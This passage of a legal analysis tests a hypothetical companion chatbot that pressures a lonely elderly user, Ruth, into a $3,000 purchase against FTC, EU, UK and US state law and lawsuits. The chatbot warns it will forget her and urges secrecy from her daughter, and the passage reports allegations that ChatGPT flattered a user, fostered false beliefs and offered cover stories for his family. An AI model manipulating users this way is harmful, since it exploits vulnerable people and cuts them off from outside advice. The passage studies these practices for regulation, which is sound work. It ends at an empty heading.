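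A chatbot that writes a new pitch for each user is harder to document. The FTC would need the company's logs, because an investigator's test account would not contain six months of memories and the model might never generate the pitch it gave Ruth.

A regulator would not have to prove that every conversation broke the law. The Genesis Tech complaint alleges misconduct "in numerous instances", and investigators could establish something similar from a sample. Suppose the company has a million sales conversations, and investigators read 1,000 at random and find that 80 of them, or 8%, include a warning about forgetting the user. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the full set probably contains between 63,000 and 97,000 such conversations.

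The count would not show how many of the warnings were misleading or unfair. If only some plans erase old memories, the same warning could be true for some users and false for others. A plea that frightens Ruth may make the student laugh. The company could therefore argue that each conversation needs its own assessment, which would be a serious obstacle when there are tens of thousands of them.

The FTC would do best to focus on what is the same for everyone, as the Australian regulator did in the college case. Here that means the instruction to raise sales and the decision to let the sales pitch draw on private memories. The FTC's case would also be easier to prove than a claim under *Amadio*, because it would not need to show what anyone at the company knew. In a 2023 post, FTC staff warned companies against using generative AI to steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions,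 "deliberately or not", and mentioned ads customized to specific people as one use that needed care. The post is guidance and does not bind courts.

### What the FTC could charge in Ruth's case

If the company does not delete monthly subscribers' memories, the warning about forgetting is a false statement that helped sell a $3,000 product. The FTC has long experience with false statements, and it should not matter much that a model generated this one. A charge of hiding a term would also fit existing cases if only the fine print limits "lifetime" to the lifetime of the app.

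The secret instruction to raise sales might also be deceptive. On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement saying that AI companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer their systems towards "unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. The FTC reasons partly that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

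Ruth presumably did not expect her companion to be trying to sell her things. But the FTC's draft policy is mainly about accuracy and ideological bias, and according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, it was open for comment and could change. The FTC also has an inquiry into companion chatbots, which could lead to a case more like Ruth's.

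The case is much harder if the warning was true, because the FTC would then have to rely on unfairness. A $3,000 payment for a plan that may never pay for itself is probably a substantial injury. The company would point to the benefits of a companion that remembers its users, but those benefits do not depend on using their fears to sell things. The difficulty is showing that Ruth could not reasonably have avoided the loss. She saw the price and agreed to pay it, unlike Genesis Tech's customers, who could not avoid charges they did not know about.

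The 1980 statement describes unfair selling as taking advantage of an obstacle to free choice, so the FTC would have to argue that the company did this to Ruth. Her fear of being forgotten is some evidence of an obstacle. The advice not to tell her daughter may be better evidence, because a reasonable person in Ruth's position would have avoided the loss by asking someone else. A court that gave weight to the footnote about "coercive-like practices" could still find that the chatbot's plea was not coercive enough, because Ruth could end it by closing the app.

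The FTC, like the Australian regulator, would have an easier case if every customer received the same pitch. It would matter little that the student was unmoved, because many lonely people would have read the same words. Companies therefore have a perverse incentive to vary their pressure for each customer, because doing so makes them harder to sue.

If the chatbot gave only accurate reasons, the FTC would probably not act against the company. The agency could argue that omitting the 200 months was deceptive, but Ruth knew both prices and could have calculated that figure herself. Amazon's customers, by contrast, lacked facts that only Amazon could give them.

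## European and British rules on manipulation and vulnerable consumers

If Ruth lived in Ireland, she could rely on the European Union's definition of undue influence in consumer sales, set out in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. All 27 member states have turned the Directive into national law. The FTC would have to show that Ruth could not reasonably have avoided the loss, but the Directive has no such requirement. She also would not have to prove the relationship of trust that presumed undue influence requires in England.

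### Undue influence as a consumer-law term

Article 2(j) defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". Under Article 8, a practice that uses undue influence is aggressive, and therefore illegal, if it also significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads her to make a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include buying something, paying for it, keeping it and exercising a right to cancel. These effects need only be likely, so a regulator can act before anyone has lost money.

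Under Article 9, a judge should consider the timing, place and persistence of the practice, any threatening or abusive language, obstacles to leaving the contract, and threats to do something illegal. The judge should also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This last factor fits Ruth's case best, but it counts only if the trader knew about the circumstance.

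The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the judge considers the average member of that group instead. Article 5(3) also protects people whom the company did not target. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this, the judge again considers the average member of that group.

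These standards date from a time when sellers mostly addressed the public or large segments of it. In 2021 the European Commission published guidance that adapts them to personalized selling. It accepted that vulnerability can depend on a person's circumstances, and suggested that a highly personalized practice could be assessed from the perspective of the single person who received it. The guidance does not bind judges, but a judge who followed it would ask how the pitch was likely to affect Ruth herself.

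### The courier and the loan

The EU's Court of Justice explained undue influence in *Orange Polska* (C-628/17, 2019). Customers of a Polish phone company ordered contracts online or by phone, then had to sign or refuse them at the door while the courier waited. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, provided customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It would become aggressive if the courier made the customer uncomfortable or confused her thinking. The court's examples included warning her that a delay would mean a worse deal and telling her that the courier's employer might give him a bad assessment if she did not sign.

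The courier's plea about his job is useful to Ruth because it resembles a companion's appeal to guilt. It does not threaten the customer, and it may well be true. The court also said that influence can be undue without being unlawful in itself, if it actively puts pressure on the consumer's will.

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), an Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's consumer regulator considered this an aggressive practice and wanted the lender to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. The Court of Justice held that offering the products together was not automatically aggressive, but that a regulator that found an unfair practice could require a pause if no milder measure would work. The Court kept the existing definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions. The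 legal scholar Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, reads this as lowering the diligence the law expects of consumers.

### Ruth's claim under the Directive

The company has power over Ruth because it controls a companion she depends on and decides what the companion remembers. The warning about forgetting her is pressure. The company would rightly point out that the courier stood at the door waiting for a signature, whereas Ruth could have closed the app and thought about it until morning. But the best use of that time would have been to talk to her daughter, and the chatbot advised her against it.

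The price is less of a problem here than under unconscionability, because Ruth has to show only that the pressure was likely to make her pay the $3,000, not that the amount was grossly unfair. She also may not need to prove that an employee knew about her fear. A trader's awareness matters to one of the Article 9 factors, but Article 5(3) requires only that the company could have foreseen the effect on a vulnerable group. A company that sells companionship can foresee that some of its customers are old and lonely. On these facts the Directive gives Ruth a better claim than any of the American or common-law rules, though a judge who thought she could easily have walked away might still reject it.

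If every customer received the same pitch, the student would probably lose, because a casual 22-year-old user is unlikely to feel much pressure from it. A regulator could still challenge the script over its effect on the app's lonely older users. If the chatbot gave Ruth only accurate reasons, it did not pressure her, and the practice would not be aggressive.

Regulators and consumer organizations bring many of the cases under the Directive. Since 2022, member states have also had to give individual consumers remedies such as compensation, a lower price or the right to end the contract.

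### Whether addictive design is already undue influence

Some scholars argue that a design that keeps people using a service can break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive even if the company never makes a sales pitch. Fabrizio Esposito and Thaís Maciel Cathoud Ferreira defended a version of this view in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024).

The argument starts from the company's power to design the service, watch how people use it, and keep testing changes until they stay longer. If those changes pressure users and make it hard for them to decide when to stop, the company is exploiting its power in the way Article 2(j) describes. The argument also requires treating staying on the service as a transactional decision, although the user pays nothing for the extra hour. The Commission's 2021 guidance already does this. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in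 *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that a new proposal would write it into law.

The argument is weakest on pressure. An endless feed makes it easy to continue, but that is hard to compare with a courier who pleads for a signature. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to log off is much closer to the courier, so the argument is stronger for some companion chatbots than for the video feeds that usually dominate discussions of addictive design.

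### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. Both apply to companies that supply or use AI systems. The table sets out their elements.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Probably met under (a), doubtful under (b) |
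| Aim or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough | She can rely on the effect |
| Distortion of behaviour | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision and causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts the person's behaviour | Probably met if she would not have bought the plan without the warning |
| Harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm to that person or another person | Doubtful |

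The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly in its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts. A system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earned high scores in training, can fall under the ban even if the company's staff never planned the pitch. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for individuals, to the point of causing significant harm. Ruth's chatbot fits this example well, except for the significant harm.

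The ban on exploiting vulnerability in Article 5(1)(b) does not fit Ruth's case well. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness as such from the "specific social or economic situation" it covers, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a). Ruth would therefore have to rely on her age. The Commission gives the example of a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity by targeting them with deceptive personalized offers. But nothing suggests that Ruth's cognitive capacity is reduced, and the chatbot used her fear of being alone, which younger people can share.

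Significant harm is the hardest element to prove under either ban. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing $3,000 could be serious for a pensioner with small savings, but a refund could reverse it. A regulator would have a stronger case if the chatbot had also drawn Ruth away from her family over several months.

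A regulator could also consider the harm to customers other than Ruth, since Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to a group. If 5,000 customers bought the plan after similar warnings, together they paid $15 million. It is uncertain whether many moderate losses add up to one significant harm, and a company would argue that the ban is meant for more serious cases.

The guidelines allow ordinary persuasion. They also allow companions with a warm, human-like manner, provided the companions do not use other manipulative techniques that could create a seriously unhealthy attachment. The pitch that gives only accurate reasons would therefore probably be lawful.

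A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined anyone under either ban. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not design these bans for relationships between people and chatbots.

### The fine on Replika's maker

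Italy has penalized a companion-chatbot company, but under privacy law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had not checked their ages.

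These findings do not concern how Replika persuaded people to spend money, so the fine is not a precedent on manipulation. It does suggest a practical approach for regulators, who can ask a company for its legal basis and read its privacy notice without having to decide whether a conversation was manipulative.

The GDPR could also help Ruth before she buys anything. The company needs a legal basis for using her memories to sell to her, and a basis for using them in conversation may not cover that. If she objects to direct marketing, the company must stop using her data for it. But that right is of little use if she does not know the company is using her memories this way.

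### The gap in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, bans dark patterns on online platforms. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban covers only services that store what users post and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it does not apply to a private conversation with a companion chatbot.

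Article 25 also does not apply to practices that the Directive or the GDPR covers. Since the Directive covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers, Article 25 does not apply to many of the dark patterns that cost people money. *Digital manipulation* (Andrews and Pruska, 2026) reports that a German appeal court stopped a consumer organization from using the Digital Services Act against alleged dark patterns on a ticketing website. In April 2026 the case was before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

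The practices in this gap can still be illegal under the Directive, but a regulator has to prove more than manipulative design. It must show misleading or aggressive conduct, or a breach of professional diligence that distorts consumers' behaviour.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close this gap. The Act would repeal the Directive and move most of its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The rules on aggressive practices would remain. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the largest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years.

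Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act uses much of the wording of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies it to every business with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal also bans ten specific dark patterns in all circumstances. These include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). If a chatbot urged a customer three times to stay before letting her cancel, a regulator could argue that this was a banned pattern and would not have to prove that it influenced her.

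Under Article 17, companies would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including some AI interactions. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a draft seen by journalists covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximizing features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models.

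Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that the result will resemble cookie banners and that companies could use the off switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation. An off switch seems an especially weak protection for users of AI companions, since people attached to a companion may not want to make it colder.

The proposal does less about personalized persuasion than earlier EU work on it suggested. In 2025 the Commission consulted on targeting that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In draft conclusions, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, also named personalization that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities as a problem. In its impact assessment, the Commission then preferred a general ban on personalized advertising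 that exploits such vulnerabilities.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12, the proposal's rule on personalized advertising, does not include this ban. It covers only minors and especially sensitive data, such as health data. Article 13 restricts harmful personalized prices when the company knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Ruth is an adult who paid the same price as everyone else, and her fear of being alone may not count as health data. She would have to rely on Article 10 or the rules on aggressive practices.

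Article 26 would help in a different case, where software can make contracts for a consumer. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the software must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Suppose Ruth's chatbot could book the advertiser's $3,000 cruise for her and the company earned a commission. The chatbot would have to tell her about the commission and get her confirmation before booking, even if she had allowed it to book without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It is narrower than the fiduciary duty that Lange and Marks want, because a company that disclosed its commission could still press Ruth to confirm.

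A separate proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, addresses emotional dependence more directly. It would bar AI companions that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and Roeingh notes that this duty would extend to general chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But the KIDS Act covers children, so it gives Ruth no claim.

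Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch and colleagues' publisher cites a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

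### Who counts as vulnerable

The proposal would also change the test in Article 5(3), replacing infirmity, age or credulity with disability, age, credulity, or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and her colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances and not just from membership of a category. Severe loneliness might qualify at any age. But the gravity requirement could exclude someone who is merely tired or having a bad week, and software can detect and exploit those states too.

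Many consumer-law scholars think anyone can be vulnerable online, because companies observe people, infer their weaknesses and adapt to them. Domínguez de Olazábal says money worries, exhaustion, distress and loneliness can change how someone responds to a pitch. The DSA Observatory (2026), an Amsterdam research project, proposes making it explicit that a company breaches its duty of professional diligence if it exploits "digital vulnerability" or its informational advantage over consumers. This would protect people whose situation is not grave, and courts would not have to decide who belongs to a vulnerable group.

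The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data-policy think tank, objects that EU law already protects recognized kinds of vulnerability, for example through the GDPR's special rules on children and sensitive data. Those rules leave out Ruth, because she is not a child and her vulnerability is not clearly a health matter.

Goanta is more sympathetic to the idea of situational vulnerability, but she thinks personalizing the legal standard would be a mistake. She argues that calling everyone online vulnerable makes the term meaningless, and that the law may then neglect children, people with addictions and others who always need more protection. Standards that vary between individuals would make it hard for businesses to know what the law requires, and national courts would reach different answers. Profiling is also too unreliable to decide people's rights. She also thinks the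 focus on interfaces draws attention away from people who lie to consumers or exploit their feelings, such as influencers who hide that a brand is paying them.

Her objection about accuracy is strong against a law that would make companies profile customers in order to protect them. A company that relied on a model's guesses about age, which Zaman and Garimella found unreliable, could miss people like Ruth. Articles 12 and 13 of the proposal avoid this problem by not requiring companies to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. But the objection is much weaker once a company has already profiled a customer and acted on the result. A court can see that the chatbot stored Ruth's fear and then used it to sell to her without needing a general theory of her vulnerability.

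The same answer partly addresses Goanta's concern about legal certainty. A company that wants a predictable standard can give everyone the same pitch or keep sensitive memories out of its sales prompts. Her first objection is harder to answer. If the law treats all app users as equally vulnerable, it provides no basis for protecting Ruth more than the student. The better test would be whether the company exploited a particular weakness that it had found or could foresee, with the existing protection for groups such as children kept in place.

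### British consumer law

Britain kept the Directive's main ideas after leaving the EU. On April 6, 2025, the consumer part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the Directive. Aggressive practices still mean harassment, coercion or undue influence, and the test is still whether the practice is likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The Act lists circumstances alongside age, health and credulity as reasons a group of consumers may be vulnerable, so British law already recognizes vulnerability that comes from someone's situation.

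The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer regulator, can now enforce these rules without first going to court. It can decide that a business has broken them, order the business to compensate customers, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 it opened its first eight investigations under these powers, into practices such as hidden fees, time-limited offers and pre-selected extras. These investigations resemble the FTC's cases more than Ruth's, and no published CMA decision appears to concern a chatbot's sales pitch.

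An individual would find it harder to act alone. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) summarizes an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO. They tested British law on four invented cases, including an assistant that made purchases against its user's financial interests and a companion that shifted its user's politics. They found serious gaps in the routes to redress in all four. One reason was the difficulty of getting evidence. British data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how the assistant worked in a particular case.

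Ruth has an advantage over many claimants because the pitch is in her chat history. Under rules that date from 2014, a consumer can usually undo a purchase within 90 days if an aggressive practice was a significant factor in her decision. If her daughter discovered the plan after the 90 days, Ruth could still claim presumed undue influence, which has no such short deadline. She could therefore lose the simpler claim by following the chatbot's advice to keep the purchase secret.

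## Chatbot statutes and lawsuits since 2025

Most of the laws Ruth has tried so far predate chatbots. Since 2025, several American states have passed statutes specifically on companion chatbots, and state attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under general consumer laws. Washington's statute lists tactics much like those Ruth's chatbot used, but that part protects only minors.

### Four state laws compared

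New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Oregon and Washington passed theirs in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| State | Duties to all users | Extra duties to minors | Who can sue, and for how much |
|---|---|---|---|
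| New York | Say that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours; have a plan for users who mention suicide | None in the 2025 law | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human; have a suicide plan | Reminders to take breaks; limits on sexual content | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
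| Oregon | A disclosure rule; a published suicide plan | Limits on manipulative techniques | Injured users, with statutory damages |
| Washington | Say that the chatbot is artificial, at the start and every three hours; have a published suicide plan | Hourly reminders; limits on sexual content and manipulative techniques | Injured users, for their losses; the attorney general |

New York and California mainly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond properly to a user in crisis. Neither state's law stops a chatbot from pleading with a lonely adult to keep talking. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's law lacks the restrictions on manipulative techniques in Washington's and Oregon's newer laws.

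Statutory damages matter because many losses from a chatbot are small or hard to price. They are a fixed sum that a claimant can recover without proving how much she lost. Oregon offers them and Washington does not, as LexBlog reported while the Washington bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

A user in Washington has to sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to "business or property". The court can triple the damages, up to $25,000. A teenager who spent $50 on gifts for a companion chatbot could recover $50, or $150 if tripled. A teenager who stopped seeing friends but paid nothing might have no claim and would have to rely on the attorney general to act.

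### What Washington forbids

Governor Bob Ferguson signed the Washington bill on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It gives eight examples, and the table matches each to the closest sign of undue influence in *Odorizzi* or California's newer definition.

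| Technique in the Washington law | Closest sign of undue influence | Ruth's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to come back for emotional support | Dependency | No evidence |
| Excessive praise meant to build attachment or prolong use | Using affection | No evidence |
| Imitating a romantic partner | Using affection | No evidence |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | Exploiting the person's distress | No, because Ruth was not trying to leave |
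| Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Controlling contact with others | Doubtful on one piece of advice |
| Encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults | Secrecy; no outside adviser | Yes, if her daughter counts as a trusted adult |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting the user must return often | Haste, though only loosely | No evidence |
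| Asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Dwelling on the bad consequences of delay | Yes; it warned that it might forget her |

The last example fits Ruth's purchase best. *Odorizzi* has no exact counterpart to it, since the court was considering a person pressured to sign something, not a relationship that one side could sell. A court applying the older doctrine would have to work out for itself why a warning about forgetting is worse than an ordinary sales pitch, whereas Washington's legislature has already decided that question for minors.

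The statute also requires much less proof than undue influence does. Nobody has to show that the user trusted the chatbot, that the price called for explanation, or that the technique changed a decision. Section 6 makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general could sue a company that made such pitches even if no child bought anything.

The law requires the company only to take "reasonable measures", so one bad message that got past a well-tested filter may not break it. A company would have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable if it instructed its model to raise sales, gave it access to private memories and never tested the result. Sending every user the same words is no defence, since this part of the law does not mention personalization. A pitch that gave a minor only accurate reasons to buy would probably be lawful.

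A bigger weakness is that these duties apply only if the company knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. The law doesn't add "or should have known", so a company whose software has only guessed that a user is 15 could say it does not know. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that such guesses are often wrong. The knowledge requirement also gives a company that sells to the general public a reason not to ask users their age.

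### Why the list leaves Ruth out

Ruth, who is 78, gets only the protections that apply to all users. The chatbot must tell her every three hours that it is artificial, which she already knows, but it doesn't have to tell her that the company has instructed it to sell her things. She doesn't know about those instructions and would probably find that disclosure more useful.

The Washington law gives its clearest rule on manipulative selling only to minors, the customers who need it least to get out of a contract. In American contract law, a minor can usually undo a purchase because of her age, without proving that anyone manipulated her, while an adult like Ruth can't. The age limit would be odd if the law were mainly meant to protect people from bad purchases, but the legislature's findings show that it was more worried about emotional dependency, sexual content, self-harm, and children who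 may lose sight of the difference between a person and a machine.

Ruth's lawyer could still try to use the list. The Consumer Protection Act covers adults too, and the legislature recognized in its findings that "personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" may influence users of any age. The lawyer could argue that if asking a 17-year-old girl for money to preserve a relationship is unfair, it does not become fair when she turns 18. The company would answer that the legislature had adults in mind when it wrote the disclosure rules and chose not to extend the list to them. That answer is strong if Ruth relies on the new statute but weaker if she relies on the older Act, because the new statute contains no rule that everything outside the list is fair.

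The law also extends beyond companion apps to any system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. That could include a general-purpose assistant with memory. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, in *A view from DC*, expects broad definitions like this to conflict with the growing use of similar technology across the economy.

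Customer-service bots are exempt unless they sustain a relationship and generate replies likely to elicit emotional responses. A shop's bot that remembers a customer's shoe size should therefore stay exempt, but it may lose the exemption if it also remembers her divorce and asks how she is coping.

### Garcia and Kentucky

Megan Garcia brought the case that drew the most attention to companion chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued that October, alleging that the characters had presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, until her son no longer wanted to live outside the app. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and a breach of Florida's unfair practices law.

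In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the characters' output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families but did not publish the terms.

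Because the case settled, no court decided whether the app manipulated Setzer or caused his death. To decide whether Garcia's allegations supported a legal claim, Judge Conway had to assume they were true, so her ruling is not evidence of what happened. It is still useful to later claimants on the design question.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the same month as the settlement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer-protection statutes, privacy laws and rules on online services for children. A state can sue this way without a grieving family as the claimant, and it can ask for changes to the product as well as money.

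### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida went further on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as the company. Most of it concerns physical danger, including suicides and shootings that the state connects to ChatGPT. It has ten counts:

- four under Florida's unfair practices statute, for unfair conduct, unconscionable conduct, deception and breaches of children's privacy rules;
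- two for negligence and gross negligence;
- two for product defects, one about design and one about missing warnings;
- one for fraudulent misrepresentation;
- one for public nuisance, meaning harm to the community in general.

The state's claims do not include undue influence, which is unsurprising because a state suing over public safety has no contract or gift of its own to undo. Garcia did not plead it either. Ruth can infer little from these omissions about whether a court would accept her claim.

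Florida's complaint against OpenAI describes something close to an abuse of trust. The state alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to agree with users, imitate human empathy and refer to itself as "I", so that people would confide in it and keep talking, and that this gave OpenAI more data and led people to pay for more expensive subscriptions. It also objects to the memory feature, which it says was on by default and let ChatGPT simulate a personal connection.

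One of Florida's examples resembles Ruth's purchase in several ways. Allan Brooks, who lives in Canada and never finished high school, was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT when it told him he had "pierced the veil". Over the following weeks it convinced him that he had made discoveries about encryption and time travel. It told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. It also offered him cover stories for his family. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages and agreed with him in 86%.

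If that account is accurate, ChatGPT created a false belief, sold him a subscription on the basis of that belief, and helped him hide what he was doing from people who might have talked him out of it. But the attorney general took the account from a magazine article, and no court has tested it. Florida does not allege that OpenAI instructed the model to sell upgrades to people in Brooks's state of mind. A monthly subscription is also too cheap to call for explanation under *Etridge*, so consumer law fits his purchase better than undue influence does.

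Florida's unconscionability claim against OpenAI is weaker than the facts it alleges. The state quotes the test from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas*. To show that users lacked a meaningful choice, it cites the take-it-or-leave-it terms of use and the difficulty of understanding how ChatGPT works. To show one-sided terms, it alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety and built in too few safeguards, which may be serious product faults but aren't contract terms.

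The state would have done better to rely on the wording of its statute, which forbids unconscionable "acts or practices" and does not mention terms. If a court read it that way, it would help Ruth, whose complaint is about how the chatbot sold the plan.

Florida's unfairness count is more promising for someone like Ruth. One definition the state cites covers conduct that offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. That wording is broader than the modern federal test, so it might matter less in Florida that Ruth would have difficulty showing she couldn't have just closed the app. But the state also cites a 2014 appeal decision that used the federal test, and a judge could apply that test to Ruth.

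Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If Ruth's company had sold 5,000 plans with similar warnings and the court counted each sale separately, the maximum would be $50 million, more than three times the $15 million that customers paid. A separate provision raises the limit to $15,000 for violations against people aged 60 or over, so Florida law does recognize that older customers may need more protection. The state did not invoke that provision against OpenAI.

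### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight rely on state consumer-protection law. Nebraska sued under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to the radio station KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

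Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, which has little to do with how a chatbot treats its users.

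Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of seeming compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can prove this with transcripts, a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's advice to keep secrets is an unfair practice. The ruling might depend on the users' ages.

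OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, reminders to take breaks and safeguards for teenagers. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or building skills. These figures are evidence against the suggestion that most teenagers are dependent on ChatGPT, but they do not rebut a claim about the heaviest users, because a small group could spend several hours a day on it without raising the average above 15 minutes.

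The number of lawsuits makes the allegations look better supported than they are, because some suits repeat material from others. Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and Florida took much of its account of several deaths from other people's complaints. The chat transcripts cited in these suits may be strong evidence, but courts have yet to examine most of them.

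Many of these cases may settle. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children, ending a trial over social media addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT talks to people without a judge ruling on whether the way it talked before was illegal.

### Which of these claims would work for Ruth

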